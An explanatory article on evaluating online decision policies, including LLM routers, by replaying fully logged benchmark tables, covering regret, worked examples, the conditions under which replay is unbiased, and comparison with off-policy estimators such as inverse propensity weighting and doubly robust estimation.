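# Offline replay of fully logged benchmark data: how it evaluates online decision policies, and when the results can be trusted

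## What does it mean to replay a dataset as a live stream?

Offline replay tests an online decision policy on recorded data. Such a policy is a rule that takes cases one at a time, picks one option for each, and may change its behaviour as results come in. For example, a policy might pick a headline for each visitor to a news site, or choose which language model should answer each prompt, a task called model routing. Testing a new policy on real users takes time and can give them worse results. If a dataset already records how every option did on every case, an evaluator can instead give the policy the cases one by one, reveal only the result of the option it picks each time, and add up those results to get a score.

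### The online decision problem

The textbook version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes it using K options (the "arms") and T rounds. In round t, the policy picks an option aₜ and collects a reward between 0 and 1. In the basic model, each option's reward comes from a fixed distribution that the policy does not know. If the options are headlines, the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

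The policy usually has some information before it chooses, such as the visitor's location or the text of the prompt. This information is called the context. An option can be excellent in some contexts and terrible in others, so the policy has to learn a mapping from contexts to options instead of a single best option. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) describes model routing in these terms. The context is a numerical embedding of the prompt, the options are the models, and the reward trades answer quality against cost. The router observes a true reward only for the model it called.

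That last restriction, called bandit feedback, makes the problem hard. Slivkins contrasts the news site, which learns nothing about the headlines it did not show, with an investor who buys one stock each morning and can look up in the evening how all the others did. The investor has full feedback. A shop that sets prices gets more feedback than the news site but less than the investor, since a customer who buys at one price would also have bought at any lower one.

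Under bandit feedback, a policy that always picks option 1 never finds out whether option 2 is better, but trying option 2 loses reward if it is worse. This is called the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. A simple policy called Explore-First tries every option N times, then stays with the one that has the best average. A large N wastes rounds on bad options, but with a small N the averages may be off by roughly √(log T / N), where T is the number of rounds, so the policy may settle permanently on the wrong option. Slivkins chooses N to balance these two losses and shows that the expected total loss grows no faster than about T^(2/3), times a factor that depends on log T and the number of options, K. Policies that use the rewards so far to guide exploration, for instance by dropping an option once it is clearly worse than another, reduce the growth to about √T. Over 10,000 rounds,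 ignoring constants and the other factors, T^(2/3) is roughly 460 and √T is 100.

### Regret, and what it is measured against

The loss in question is regret, the reward lost relative to a stated comparator. Slivkins defines it as

R(T) = μ⋆·T − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

where μ(a) is the mean reward of option a and μ⋆ is the highest of those means. The first term is what a player who knew the best option from the start would expect to earn. Outside a simulation nobody knows the means, so for a recorded sequence of rewards it is easier to work with the rewards themselves:

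R = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

Here rₜ(a) is the reward of option a in round t, and the comparator is the fixed option with the highest total reward over the whole stream. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses this comparator for both full feedback and bandit feedback, although the learner has less information under bandit feedback.

When there are contexts, the best fixed option may be too easy to beat. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) measures regret against the best policy in a stated class. Sridhar and colleagues use the model with the highest expected reward for each prompt. The most demanding comparator is the hindsight oracle, which takes the best recorded outcome in each row. When outcomes depend partly on luck, the oracle also exploits that luck, which no policy that has to choose beforehand can do. Routing benchmarks tend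 to report both a weak and a strong comparator. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares every router with a "Best Single" model and an "Oracle", both picked in hindsight. A regret figure means little unless its comparator is stated, as a small example will show.

### The replay loop

Replay needs a fully logged table, meaning a dataset with one row per case and a recorded outcome for every option in that row. Row t holds a context xₜ and K rewards, rₜ(1) to rₜ(K). The loop then runs like this:

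1. Draw the next row, usually from an order shuffled in advance.
2. Show the policy the context, and nothing else from the row.
3. Take the policy's choice, aₜ.
4. Look up rₜ(aₜ), add it to the score and reveal that one number to the policy.
5. Let the policy update itself. (A fixed policy, one that does not learn during the stream, skips this step.)
6. Keep the other K − 1 rewards hidden and go on to the next row.

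Hiding the rewards of unchosen options from the policy turns an ordinary dataset into a bandit problem. The evaluator can still read the whole table and so can compute regret exactly. Nobody can do that in a live service, because it produces rewards only for the options chosen.

Real implementations depart from the loop a little. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (Tsai and Tran, 2026) replays 36,497 prompts with eleven language models as the options, and cuts the stream into 20 slices. Within a slice, the policy picks a model for each prompt and updates its estimate of its own uncertainty. The neural network that predicts rewards retrains only at the end of a slice, with five passes over a buffer of past choices. (This is called a "replay buffer" in machine learning, which is a different use of the word "replay".) Keeping the rest of the table hidden also takes care. The paper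 scales costs by the largest cost in the dataset, which a live router would not know at the first prompt. This probably does little harm here, since price lists give a fair idea of the maximum, but a constant computed from the whole dataset can leak information about later rows.

### Six rows by hand

For example, suppose a table has six rows, three options (A, B and C) and no contexts. The policy tries each option once, in alphabetical order, and then always picks the one with the best average among the rewards it has received.

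| Row | A | B | C | Policy picks | Reward revealed | Best in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | A | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | C | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | C | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.7 | 4.2 | 2.9 | | 2.0 | 5.0 |

After three rows the averages are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, so the policy picks A in row 4. It gets 0.2, which lowers A's average to 0.4. C now has the highest average, so the policy picks C in row 5. It gets 0.1, which lowers C's average to 0.3. A has the highest average again, so the policy picks A in row 6 and gets 0.3. Its total over the six rows is 2.0.

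The best fixed option is B, with a total of 4.2, so the policy's regret against it is 4.2 − 2.0 = 2.2. The hindsight oracle's total, from the last column, is 5.0, so regret against the oracle is 3.0. Picking at random would have earned 3.27 on average, the mean of the three option totals, so the policy did worse than chance. It explored too little. It tried B only once, in the one row where B did badly, and bandit feedback did not reveal the 0.8 and 0.9 that B would have earned in the next two rows.

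If we swap rows 1 and 2, the policy picks A for 0.5, B for 0.9 and C for 0.5, then B to the end, for a total of 4.1, double its score in the original order. The comparators stay the same, because sums and row maxima do not depend on row order, so the regrets fall to 0.1 and 0.9. Using only six rows exaggerates the effect, but a learning policy's replayed score is always for one particular order. Bietti and colleagues shuffle their datasets partly for this reason, and for some datasets they report the mean and standard error over ten reshufflings.

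### Where fully logged tables come from

The easiest source of fully logged data is a labelled classification dataset. Suppose each row is a document and the label gives its topic, one of ten. We can treat the ten topics as options and give a reward of 1 for the right one and 0 for the rest. The label then determines the reward of every option, including those nobody tried. Bietti and colleagues do this (with costs in place of rewards) for 525 multiclass datasets, including medical, gene expression and text data. They add five datasets in which a row can have several correct labels and three with graded costs. They used such data because interactive problems are very hard to evaluate in the real world beyond a handful of tasks. However, the multiclass datasets are unusual in that exactly one option is right in every row, so the hindsight oracle always gets a perfect score.

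Model routing has no ready-made labels for how well each model would do, so somebody has to run them all. *RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) did this for eleven models on eight datasets covering 64 tasks, from grade-school mathematics to coding, and stored 405,467 outcomes, each with a quality score and a dollar cost. Anyone can now test a router on these outcomes without running the models. Tsai and Tran replay this table. The newer benchmark by Li, Zhang and colleagues has two pools of models, 20 small ones and 13 flagship ones such as GPT-5. The small-model pool is complete, with 229,600 outcomes listed for 11,480 prompts and 20 models. The published count for the flagship pool is 278 short of 12,446 prompts times 13 models, so even a table built for testing routers can be missing a few outcomes.

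Tables of human reactions are much harder to fill, since each person has to try every option. Ordinary recommendation data are far from complete. One well-known Yahoo! dataset with randomly selected items covers about 1% of the possible user-item pairs. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, reached 99.6% for 1,411 users and 3,327 videos on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. They found users and videos that already overlapped heavily, then spent 15 days filling the gaps by changing the app's recommendation rule so that the missing videos appeared in those users' feeds. The table has 4,676,570 recorded reactions, and about 18,000 are still missing because some users had blocked certain video authors. The raw record is mostly viewing time, so the reward in a table like this depends on what researchers decide to count. Gao and colleagues convert viewing time to a yes or no, counting a video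 as liked if the user watched for more than twice its length.

In the first two kinds of table, each row is a document or a prompt that appears in the stream once. In KuaiRec, each row is a person, and a recommender would return to the same row many times, choosing a different video each time. The replay loop still works, but its rounds are no longer separate cases.

### Why people replay instead of going live

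The most obvious reason to replay logged data is to save money. Tsai and Tran cite the "prohibitive cost of live API experimentation", though "prohibitive" is a bit strong for a single run. Li, Zhang and colleagues spent $2,771.84 on their flagship pool, including about $500 for a language model to grade answers, and about 1,000 GPU hours on the small models. The flagship table needed thirteen calls per prompt. A live run makes one, so a router that spread its calls evenly would spend about a thirteenth of the flagship bill. The table therefore costs less than live runs once a study needs more than about thirteen of them. Comparing five policies over ten orderings takes fifty, and tuning takes many more.

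Testing a learning policy live can also give users a worse experience, because the policy has to try options that may be bad, and may try them often before it has learned much. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), who worked on the front page of Yahoo! in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, gave protecting users' experience as a reason to evaluate offline. (Their own method, rejection replay, is for partial logs, which hold only the outcome of the article actually shown.) Gao and colleagues similarly point out that live A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a system, take time and money and can fail. Most academic researchers cannot run them.

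Repeatability matters at least as much for research. Two policies tested live in different weeks get different visitors, so a gap between their scores may come from differences between the weeks. Replay can give both policies the same rows in the same order. Li, Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier routing papers for each using their own models, datasets and test procedures, which made the results hard to compare. When they ran ten routing methods on common data, many performed about equally well.

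Replaying a table still differs from running a live service. *ParetoBandit* (2026), which describes a router that works to a spending budget, relies entirely on "a fixed reward matrix". It lists this as its first limitation, because live feedback would arrive late and the mix of prompts would shift.

### Scoring first and learning afterwards

Replay has precursors in statistics that do not involve bandits. Philip Dawid named one of them "the prequential approach", combining "predictive" and "sequential", in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), published in the journal of the Royal Statistical Society. In his slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid describes taking the data points one at a time, forecasting each before seeing it, then looking at its value and moving to the next. He sums up the rule as "No peeping". Data without a natural order can also be used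 if someone arranges them in a sequence.

Dawid argues in *Prequential Analysis* that when data are forecast in sequence, no observation contributes to its own forecast. This avoids the inflated scores that usually come from testing on the training data. Cross-validation, where parts of the data take turns as the test set, avoids them too, but it lets two observations help predict each other, whereas in a sequence only earlier observations help predict later ones.

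Machine learning researchers developed nearly the same procedure and called it progressive validation. In *Beating the Hold-Out*, Blum, Kalai and Langford proposed holding out m examples, as is standard, but training on each one after testing on it instead of using it only for testing. They test on the first example, add it to the training set, retrain, test on the second, and so on, so the i-th model has learned from the original training data plus the first i − 1 held-out examples. The estimate is the average error over the m tests.

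Blum and colleagues proved that this does not spoil the test set, even though most of the test examples end up in the training data. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the probability that the estimate exceeds the true error by more than ε is below e^(−2ε²m), the same bound as for an untouched test set of size m. With 1,000 test examples and a margin of five percentage points, that probability is less than 0.7%. Given independent draws, the proof requires only that the i-th model not depend on the i-th example, though it may depend on all the earlier ones. How much the learner finds out after each test doesn't matter, so the same reasoning covers a learner that receives only bandit feedback.

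Bietti and colleagues take that step. They score a bandit policy by its progressive validation loss, (1/n) Σₜ cₜ(aₜ), which is the average cost of the options the policy chose, where the policy made each choice before learning from that row. With rewards in place of costs, this is the replay score from the loop above. For the six-row table, that score is 2.0/6, or about 0.33 per row.

The "true error" in the theorem is that of a composite model that picks at random among the m models produced along the way, not that of the last and presumably best one. Vowpal Wabbit's *Offline Policy Evaluation Using the Command Line*, a tutorial for a widely used online learning library, suggests thinking of a policy that never stops learning as a set of hyperparameters, the settings that govern how it learns. The replayed score then measures how well those settings perform over the whole stream, including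 the policy's early mistakes. Anyone who plans to freeze the policy after training and deploy the final version needs to score that version separately, on rows it wasn't trained on.

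## What must be true for the replayed score to be right?

A replayed score matches, on average, what the policy would earn live if two main conditions hold. Each row must be an independent draw from the population of cases that the policy will meet, and the policy's choices must not affect later cases or their rewards. Replay then produces every possible history with the same probability as a live run, so the expected score is right at every horizon up to the length of the table, for both learning and fixed policies.

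### The proof

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), an early study of the Yahoo! front page, proves this for rejection replay. The argument for a full table is the same but shorter, because replay doesn't have to discard any events.

Let hₜ be the history after t rounds, which consists of the contexts, the choices and the revealed rewards. Let D be the distribution of rows in the population, and let π(a | h, x) be the probability that the policy picks option a in context x after history h. Before the first round, the history is empty both live and in replay, so the two match. Now suppose they match after t − 1 rounds. Given the history so far, the probability that the next round brings context x, choice a and reward r is

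D(x) · π(a | hₜ₋₁, x) · D(r | x, a)

The first factor is the same live and in replay because the next case is drawn from D independently of what happened before. The second is the same because the same policy receives the same inputs. The third, the probability that option a gives reward r in context x, is the same because the policy chose a based only on the history and the context, so its choice carries no extra information about the hidden rewards. The probability of hₜ₋₁ matches by assumption, so multiplying it by these three factors gives the same probability for hₜ live and in replay. Repeating this step extends the result to every round.

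The proof doesn't require π to stay the same between rounds, so it covers policies that learn. Li and colleagues point out that it also covers any statistic of the history, such as how often the policy chose each option.

The number of rounds matters, however, because a learning policy usually improves over time, while a fixed policy has the same expected reward per round however long it runs. In *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) simulated a news site with ten articles over 20,000 rounds. A policy called UCB, which ignores the context, learned quickly. LinUCB, which uses the context, learned more slowly but had the better model of readers. A replay of 2,000 rounds would fairly test how such policies perform over 2,000 live rounds, but it would be a misleading test of their performance over 20,000.

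An unbiased score can also be far from the policy's expected reward in any single run. In an example by Li and colleagues, option 1 always gives a reward of 1, option 2 always gives 0, and the context is a coin flip unrelated to the rewards. The policy picks option 1 forever if the first flip is heads, and option 2 forever if it is tails. Its expected reward is 0.5 per round, but every run scores either 0 or 1 per round, however long it lasts. The policy is artificial, but real ones can also settle early on a bad option. Averaging over many runs reduces this error, whereas a longer stream may not.

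### The five assumptions

The proof relies on five assumptions, and each of them excludes something.

**The rows represent the target population.** Replaying a table of exam questions measures a router's performance on exam questions, in the proportions the table's makers chose. Suppose a fixed router averages 0.9 on easy prompts and 0.5 on hard ones. It will score 0.82 on a table where 80% of the prompts are easy, but 0.70 on live traffic that is half easy and half hard. The evaluator can correct this for a fixed policy by reweighting the two groups to match live traffic, but a learning policy needs a new replay with the right mix, because the mix also affects what it learns.

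Cases taken from real traffic can be unrepresentative too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a log omits requests that users never submitted because the old system was slow, and tasks that operators diverted by hand. If the old policy sent hard work elsewhere, the remaining cases may be artificially easy. The cases must also be drawn independently. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their Yahoo! traffic did not quite meet this condition, partly because the same people visited repeatedly.

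**Choices do not influence later contexts or rewards.** This excludes, for example, a router whose answers change what people ask next. However, choices may affect later rounds in ways the evaluator can recompute. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) describes a simulator for ordering stock. It replays historical customer demand, prices and delivery times, which do not depend on the orders, and recalculates the amount of stock in the warehouse each week. Demand here means what customers wanted, since past sales would also reflect past shortages. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) makes the general point that if the only unknown is an input that actions cannot affect, recorded inputs "can be safely replayed to evaluate any learner policy". Similarly, a router's remaining budget depends on its earlier choices, but replay can track it by subtracting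 the recorded cost of each call.

**The recorded outcome is what the option would produce now.** *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a production router whose operators can add, remove or update models between deployment intervals. A table recorded before an update contains the old model's outcomes, even if the model's name is unchanged. When an outcome is partly random, one recorded draw is enough for the proof, provided it comes from the right distribution and the row appears only once.

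**No outcome is missing.** Dropping incomplete rows changes the population. The KuaiRec users who had blocked a video's author would probably have disliked the video, so leaving those pairs out makes the users look slightly easier to please. For a fixed policy, we can bound the error from missing outcomes. LLMRouterBench's flagship pool has 278 missing outcomes and 12,446 prompts. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's score is uncertain by at most 278/12,446, or 2.2 percentage points, even if it needs all 278 missing outcomes. There is no such bound for a learning policy, since one wrong reward early on can change all its later choices.

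**The policy gets only the information it would have live.** Tsai and Tran give their router a label for each prompt's domain, one of 86 in RouterBench. Real users do not label their prompts this way, so a live router would have to predict the domain and would sometimes be wrong. The same rule applies to anything the policy learned before the stream began. OrcaRouter, for instance, starts from full feedback on its training prompts. That is a sensible way to prepare a router, but if a replay included the same prompts, it would test the router on feedback it had already been trained on.

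### Shuffling once or drawing with replacement

How the evaluator turns a table's finite set of rows into a stream determines what the score estimates. Evaluators usually shuffle the rows and use each one once. If the table is a random sample from the population, the shuffled rows are independent draws and the guarantee holds exactly.

If we instead treat the table as a fixed collection of cases, the shuffled rows are not independent, because a row that has appeared cannot appear again. *Fast Algorithms for Online Stochastic Convex Programming* (2014) notes that in random permutations generally, past observations restrict what can come next.

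For example, suppose a table has two rows and no contexts. In one row, action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. A policy picks A first, switches to B if A gave 1, and otherwise stays with A. If the row where A gives 1 comes first, the policy earns 1 + 1 = 2. In the other order it earns 0 + 1 = 1, so its average over the two orders is 1.5. With independent draws from the same two rows, no policy can average more than 0.5 per round, or 1.0 in total. The policy did better on the shuffled table because it exploited the fact that each row appears only once.

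With thousands of rows, this advantage usually becomes tiny. Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning in the Random Order Model*, note that a shuffled stream becomes indistinguishable from independent draws as it gets longer. They also construct an algorithm, Birthday-Test, for which the difference between the two is very large at any finite length. It uses losses instead of rewards, with full feedback, and picks option 1 until it sees the same loss twice or a loss that is not a multiple of 1/T. Then it starts to learn.

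If the losses are independent draws from T equally likely values, the first repeat comes after about 1.25√T rounds on average, by the birthday paradox. The algorithm therefore starts learning early, and its regret grows no faster than about √(T log T). Suppose instead that option 1 has the losses 1/T, 2/T and so on up to 1, each exactly once, in shuffled order, while option 2 always has a loss of 0. Option 1's losses never repeat, so the algorithm stays with it to the end and its total loss is about T/2.

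Birthday-Test is not a policy anyone would deploy, and Bernasconi and colleagues also give a general method for adapting algorithms designed for independent draws to shuffled data, with little effect on their regret guarantees. For ordinary policies on large tables, the difference between a shuffle and independent draws is probably too small to matter.

An evaluator can get independent draws from the table by sampling rows with replacement, which also allows a stream longer than the table, but rows will then repeat. With RouterBench's 36,497 prompts, the first repeat would come after about 240 rounds on average, and in a stream of 36,497 rounds, about 37% would show a prompt that had already appeared. A policy could memorise which model did well on which prompt and score better than it would on live traffic, unless live users repeated prompts just as often.

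Nicol and colleagues ran into this problem with partial logs. Their method draws records with replacement until each appears K times on average, where K is the number of options, and they warn that a learning policy may overfit to the repeated records. To counter this, they add a little random noise to each context, which they call jittering. In their simulations, jittering made a large difference for LinUCB on small datasets and a smaller one on larger datasets. It made no difference for UCB, which ignores contexts and so cannot overfit to them. They accepted some bias in return for much smaller errors. A full table already provides one round per row, so repeating rows helps less, unless the live run will be longer than the table.

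### One fixed sequence

Sometimes it makes no sense to treat the rows as random draws. A year of daily share prices, for instance, happened once and in one order. Replay can still measure exactly how much the policy would have earned on those rows in that order, as long as its choices would not have changed them. (If the policy makes random choices, its total varies between runs, so the evaluator has to average several.) But the result applies only to that sequence, not to next year's prices or even, as the six-row example showed, to the same rows in a different order.

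If a benchmark file happens to group its questions by subject, the replayed score can depend on the arbitrary order of the subjects. Tsai and Tran do not mention shuffling RouterBench before cutting it into slices, but the average reward of their random baseline stays between 0.31 and 0.33 throughout, which suggests that the slices were fairly similar.

Theory also covers fixed sequences of rewards. Some bandit algorithms guarantee low regret on every possible sequence, including one that an opponent designed to be as difficult as possible. But the standard interpretation of that guarantee assumes that the opponent fixes the whole sequence in advance.

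### Environments that react

Online learning theory often describes the environment as an adversary who sets the rewards. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, distinguish two main kinds. With an oblivious adversary, the reward in a round depends only on the option chosen in that round, as in weather forecasting, where earlier forecasts don't affect the weather. With an adaptive adversary, the reward can also depend on all the earlier choices, as in trading, where rivals react to each other's trades.

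A fully logged table holds one reward per option in each row, so it can represent only an oblivious environment, where rewards don't depend on earlier choices. In a reactive environment, the reward could differ for every sequence of choices up to and including the current one. With three options, there are 3⁶ = 729 such sequences at the sixth row.

Ordinary regret loses its usual meaning in a reactive environment. It compares the policy's rewards with those of another option, round by round, while keeping the policy's earlier choices fixed. Arora and colleagues describe this as a situation in which the adversary reacts to the player's original choices while the player secretly makes different ones, so nobody could actually obtain the rewards used for comparison. A policy can even achieve low regret by lowering those rewards. Suppose that picking a certain option causes every option to give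 no reward in the next round. A policy that always picks it has almost no regret, because no other option would have given more after the first round, but it has learned nothing useful.

Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret. Written with rewards instead of losses, it is

P(T) = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a, …, a) − E[Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)]

where rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) is the reward in round t after that whole sequence of choices. The first term is what the best fixed option would have earned if the policy had picked it from the start, including the environment's reactions to it. In an oblivious environment, policy regret and ordinary regret are the same.

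Ordinary regret and policy regret can differ by about T, the largest possible gap. Suppose every option gives a reward of 0 after the first round if the policy chose option y first, and a reward of 1 otherwise. A policy that starts with y has zero ordinary regret, since no later choice would have helped, but its policy regret is about T. An adversary can always make y an option that the policy might choose first, so no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T.

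If the environment's response depends only on the last few choices, a policy can do better by repeating each choice for a block of rounds and learning from the block's average. With this change, an algorithm whose ordinary regret over T rounds grows like √T has policy regret that grows like T^(2/3).

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of how a table from a reactive environment could mislead. A choice earns 0.5 if it matches the previous two choices, 1 if those two matched each other but it differs from them, and 0 if those two differed. A policy that always picks A earns 0.5 per round. Switching to B would earn 1 in any round, so the policy has high ordinary regret. But the round after a switch earns 0 whatever the policy picks, so switching cannot beat 0.5 per round in the long run.

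Now suppose somebody always picks A and, in each round, also records the reward B would have given. Apart from the first few rows, every row of the table has 0.5 for A and 1 for B. In replay, a policy that always picks B scores 1 per round, twice what it would score live. Every entry in the table is accurate, but the rewards for B apply only after a history of picking A.

### From the running score to a frozen policy

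The running score can also help a service that plans to freeze its policy. Blum and colleagues' composite model picks at random among the versions the learner produced during its run. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile showed other ways to get a good fixed policy from a single online run in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*. Getting a fixed policy from an online run is called online-to-batch conversion.

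Call the policy's state before each round a snapshot. If the n rows are independent draws and losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average true loss of the snapshots ≤ average loss during the run + √((2/n) · ln(1/δ))

With 10,000 rows and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.024, so the snapshots' true rewards average at least the replayed score minus 0.024. As in Blum and colleagues' proof, each snapshot is tested on a row it was not trained on, so the gaps between true and observed losses mostly cancel out over many rounds.

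This is consistent with the coin-flip example, where the score was off by 0.5 however long the run. In a run where the policy always picks option 1, every snapshot is worth 1, so the replayed score is right for that run's snapshots. It is wrong only as an estimate of what the learning procedure earns on average over many runs.

To deploy a single policy rather than a set of snapshots, a service can average the snapshots' predictions if the outputs are numbers, such as predicted click rates, and the loss is convex (squared error, for example). *A Generalization Bound for Online Variational Inference* (2019) gives a short proof that, in expectation, the averaged predictor's loss is no higher than the running loss. The main step is that, under a convex loss, the loss of the average prediction is never more than the average of the individual losses.

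Options can't be averaged, because there is nothing halfway between two language models. A service can instead deploy the composite model, whose expected reward equals the snapshots' average. To find one good snapshot, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues measure each snapshot's loss on all the rows that came after it, add a penalty that is larger when fewer rows remain, and choose the snapshot with the lowest total. A full table makes this easy for bandit policies, because it holds the reward for whichever option a snapshot would have chosen on those later rows.

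None of these results covers the policy's final version, because no later rows remain to test it. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) notes that recent work has looked for guarantees for the final version instead of the average. The results are also limited by their assumption that the data are independent, although *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (2024) applies the same framework to dependent data.

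## How does this differ from off-policy evaluation on partial logs?

A live service usually logs rewards only for the options it chose. If a new policy would have chosen differently in some row, its reward for that row is missing. Estimating the new policy's value from such a partial log is called off-policy evaluation, because a different policy (the logging policy) collected the data.

Averaging each option's rewards in a partial log can give biased estimates. If a router sends hard prompts to its strongest model, for example, that model's average reward will be lower than it would be across all prompts. Evaluators therefore correct for how the logging policy chose options, predict the missing rewards, or do both.

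### Estimating a fixed policy's value from a log

Suppose a log has n rows. Row k holds the context xₖ, the logged option aₖ, its reward rₖ and the propensity pₖ, the probability that the logging policy would choose that option in that context. Let π(a | x) be the probability that the new policy picks option a in context x. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) compares three estimators of the new policy's average reward.

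Inverse propensity weighting gives each logged reward a weight:

V = (1/n) Σₖ wₖ · rₖ, where wₖ = π(aₖ | xₖ) / pₖ

If the new policy always picks the same option in a given context, the weight is 1/pₖ when its choice matches the logged one and 0 when it doesn't. A matching reward that had a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the log counts ten times, to make up for the similar cases where the service chose something else. The estimate's average over all the logs the service might have produced equals the true value.

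Inverse propensity weighting requires correct propensities. The logging policy must also give a positive probability to every option the new policy might pick, because weighting cannot make up for rewards that could never have been logged. London, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Off-Policy Learning*, require the stronger condition of full support, meaning that every option has a positive probability in every context. They also warn that small propensities make the estimate very noisy. For example, a reward with a propensity of 0.001 is multiplied by 1,000. Practitioners often cap the weights, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias.

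The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V = Σₖ wₖ · rₖ / Σₖ wₖ

This estimate is a weighted average of logged rewards, so unlike the plain form, it can never exceed the highest logged reward. It is generally slightly biased, but the bias shrinks as the log grows.

The direct method uses no propensities. The evaluator trains a model r̂(x, a) to predict the reward of any option in any context, then averages the predictions for the options that the new policy would pick:

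V = (1/n) Σₖ Σₐ π(a | xₖ) · r̂(xₖ, a)

The result is only as accurate as the model. Dudík and colleagues point out that the model is usually trained without reference to the new policy, so it may be accurate for the options the old service often chose and poor for the ones the new policy would choose.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the logged rewards to correct it:

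V = (1/n) Σₖ [ Σₐ π(a | xₖ) · r̂(xₖ, a) + wₖ · (rₖ − r̂(xₖ, aₖ)) ]

Wherever the log and the new policy agree, the second term adds the model's error, weighted as before. If the propensities are right, the corrections remove the model's bias on average. If the model is right, the corrections average to zero even when the propensities are wrong. (The model should be trained on separate data, so that it hasn't already seen the rewards used to correct it.)

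The six-row table from earlier shows how these estimates behave. Suppose a service had faced those six cases, picked A, B or C with probability 1/3 each time, and happened to pick C, A, C, B, A and A. Its log would contain the rewards 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. We want to estimate the values of three policies, one that always picks A, one that always picks B and one that always picks C. For the doubly robust estimator, we use a crude reward model that always predicts 0.5.

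| Policy | Times logged | Inverse propensity | Self-normalised | Doubly robust | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Always B | 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always C | 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Plain inverse propensity weighting ranks A above B, although B is much better. On average, the service would pick each option twice, but here it picked A three times and B once, which inflated A's estimate and reduced B's. Self-normalising removes that source of error, but its estimate for B comes from a single lucky row. The direct method would give all three policies 0.5 with this model. Adding the corrections to the same useless predictions produces the best estimates in the table, though the figure for B is exactly right partly by luck.

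Dudík and colleagues derive general formulas for the biases of all three estimators. Suppose the model overestimates every reward by 0.1, the true average reward is 0.6, and errors in the recorded propensities make every weight 10% too small. The direct method is off by 0.1 and inverse propensity weighting by 0.06. The doubly robust estimator is off by 0.01, because its bias is the model's error of 0.1 multiplied by the weights' error of 10%.

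They also tried the estimators on logs from a search engine that chose whether to show a web link, a news item or a film result first. They evaluated the logging policy on its own data, so they knew the correct answer. The direct method overestimated it by 21%, while inverse propensity weighting was within 1% and the doubly robust estimator within 3%. They suspect the doubly robust estimator's error arose because the recorded probabilities didn't always match the ones the system had used.

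### What a full table makes unnecessary

With a full table, a fixed policy's value on the rows is simply

V = (1/n) Σₖ Σₐ π(a | xₖ) · rₖ(a)

Replay on fully logged data uses the direct method's formula with recorded rewards in place of predicted ones. It needs no propensities, because no policy chose which outcomes to record. Every row has an outcome for every option, so full support isn't a concern and no reward model is needed. The assumptions about the rows themselves apply to both full tables and partial logs.

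### Hiding outcomes to test the estimators

Researchers can use a full table to check methods designed for partial logs, because the full table gives the right answer directly. They hide all but one outcome in each row, apply the method to what is left, and compare its estimate with the answer from the full table.

Dudík and colleagues did this with nine public classification datasets, which had between 4 and 26 classes and between 214 and 20,000 rows. They trained a classifier on half of each dataset and measured its true error rate on the other half. In each row of that second half, they picked one class at random and kept only whether it was right. They repeated this masking 500 times per dataset to see how the estimates varied. As the theory predicts, inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator showed no bias, and the doubly robust estimator varied less. The direct method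 had a much larger bias because its linear model couldn't predict the classification errors accurately.

A masked table is an easier test than a real log, however, because the researchers choose the propensities. They know them exactly, and every option has a decent chance of being logged. The search engine's imperfect records are closer to what an evaluator will face.

### Rejection replay

The four estimators above are for fixed policies. To run a learning policy on a partial log, Li and colleagues proposed rejection replay. In its basic form it requires a log in which the service picked each of the K options with equal probability. The evaluator then does the following:

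1. Read the next logged event, which consists of a context, an option and a reward.
2. Show the policy the context and take its choice.
3. If the choice matches the logged option, reveal the reward, add it to the score and let the policy update itself.
4. If it doesn't match, discard the event and leave the policy exactly as it was.
5. Stop after T matches, or when the log runs out.

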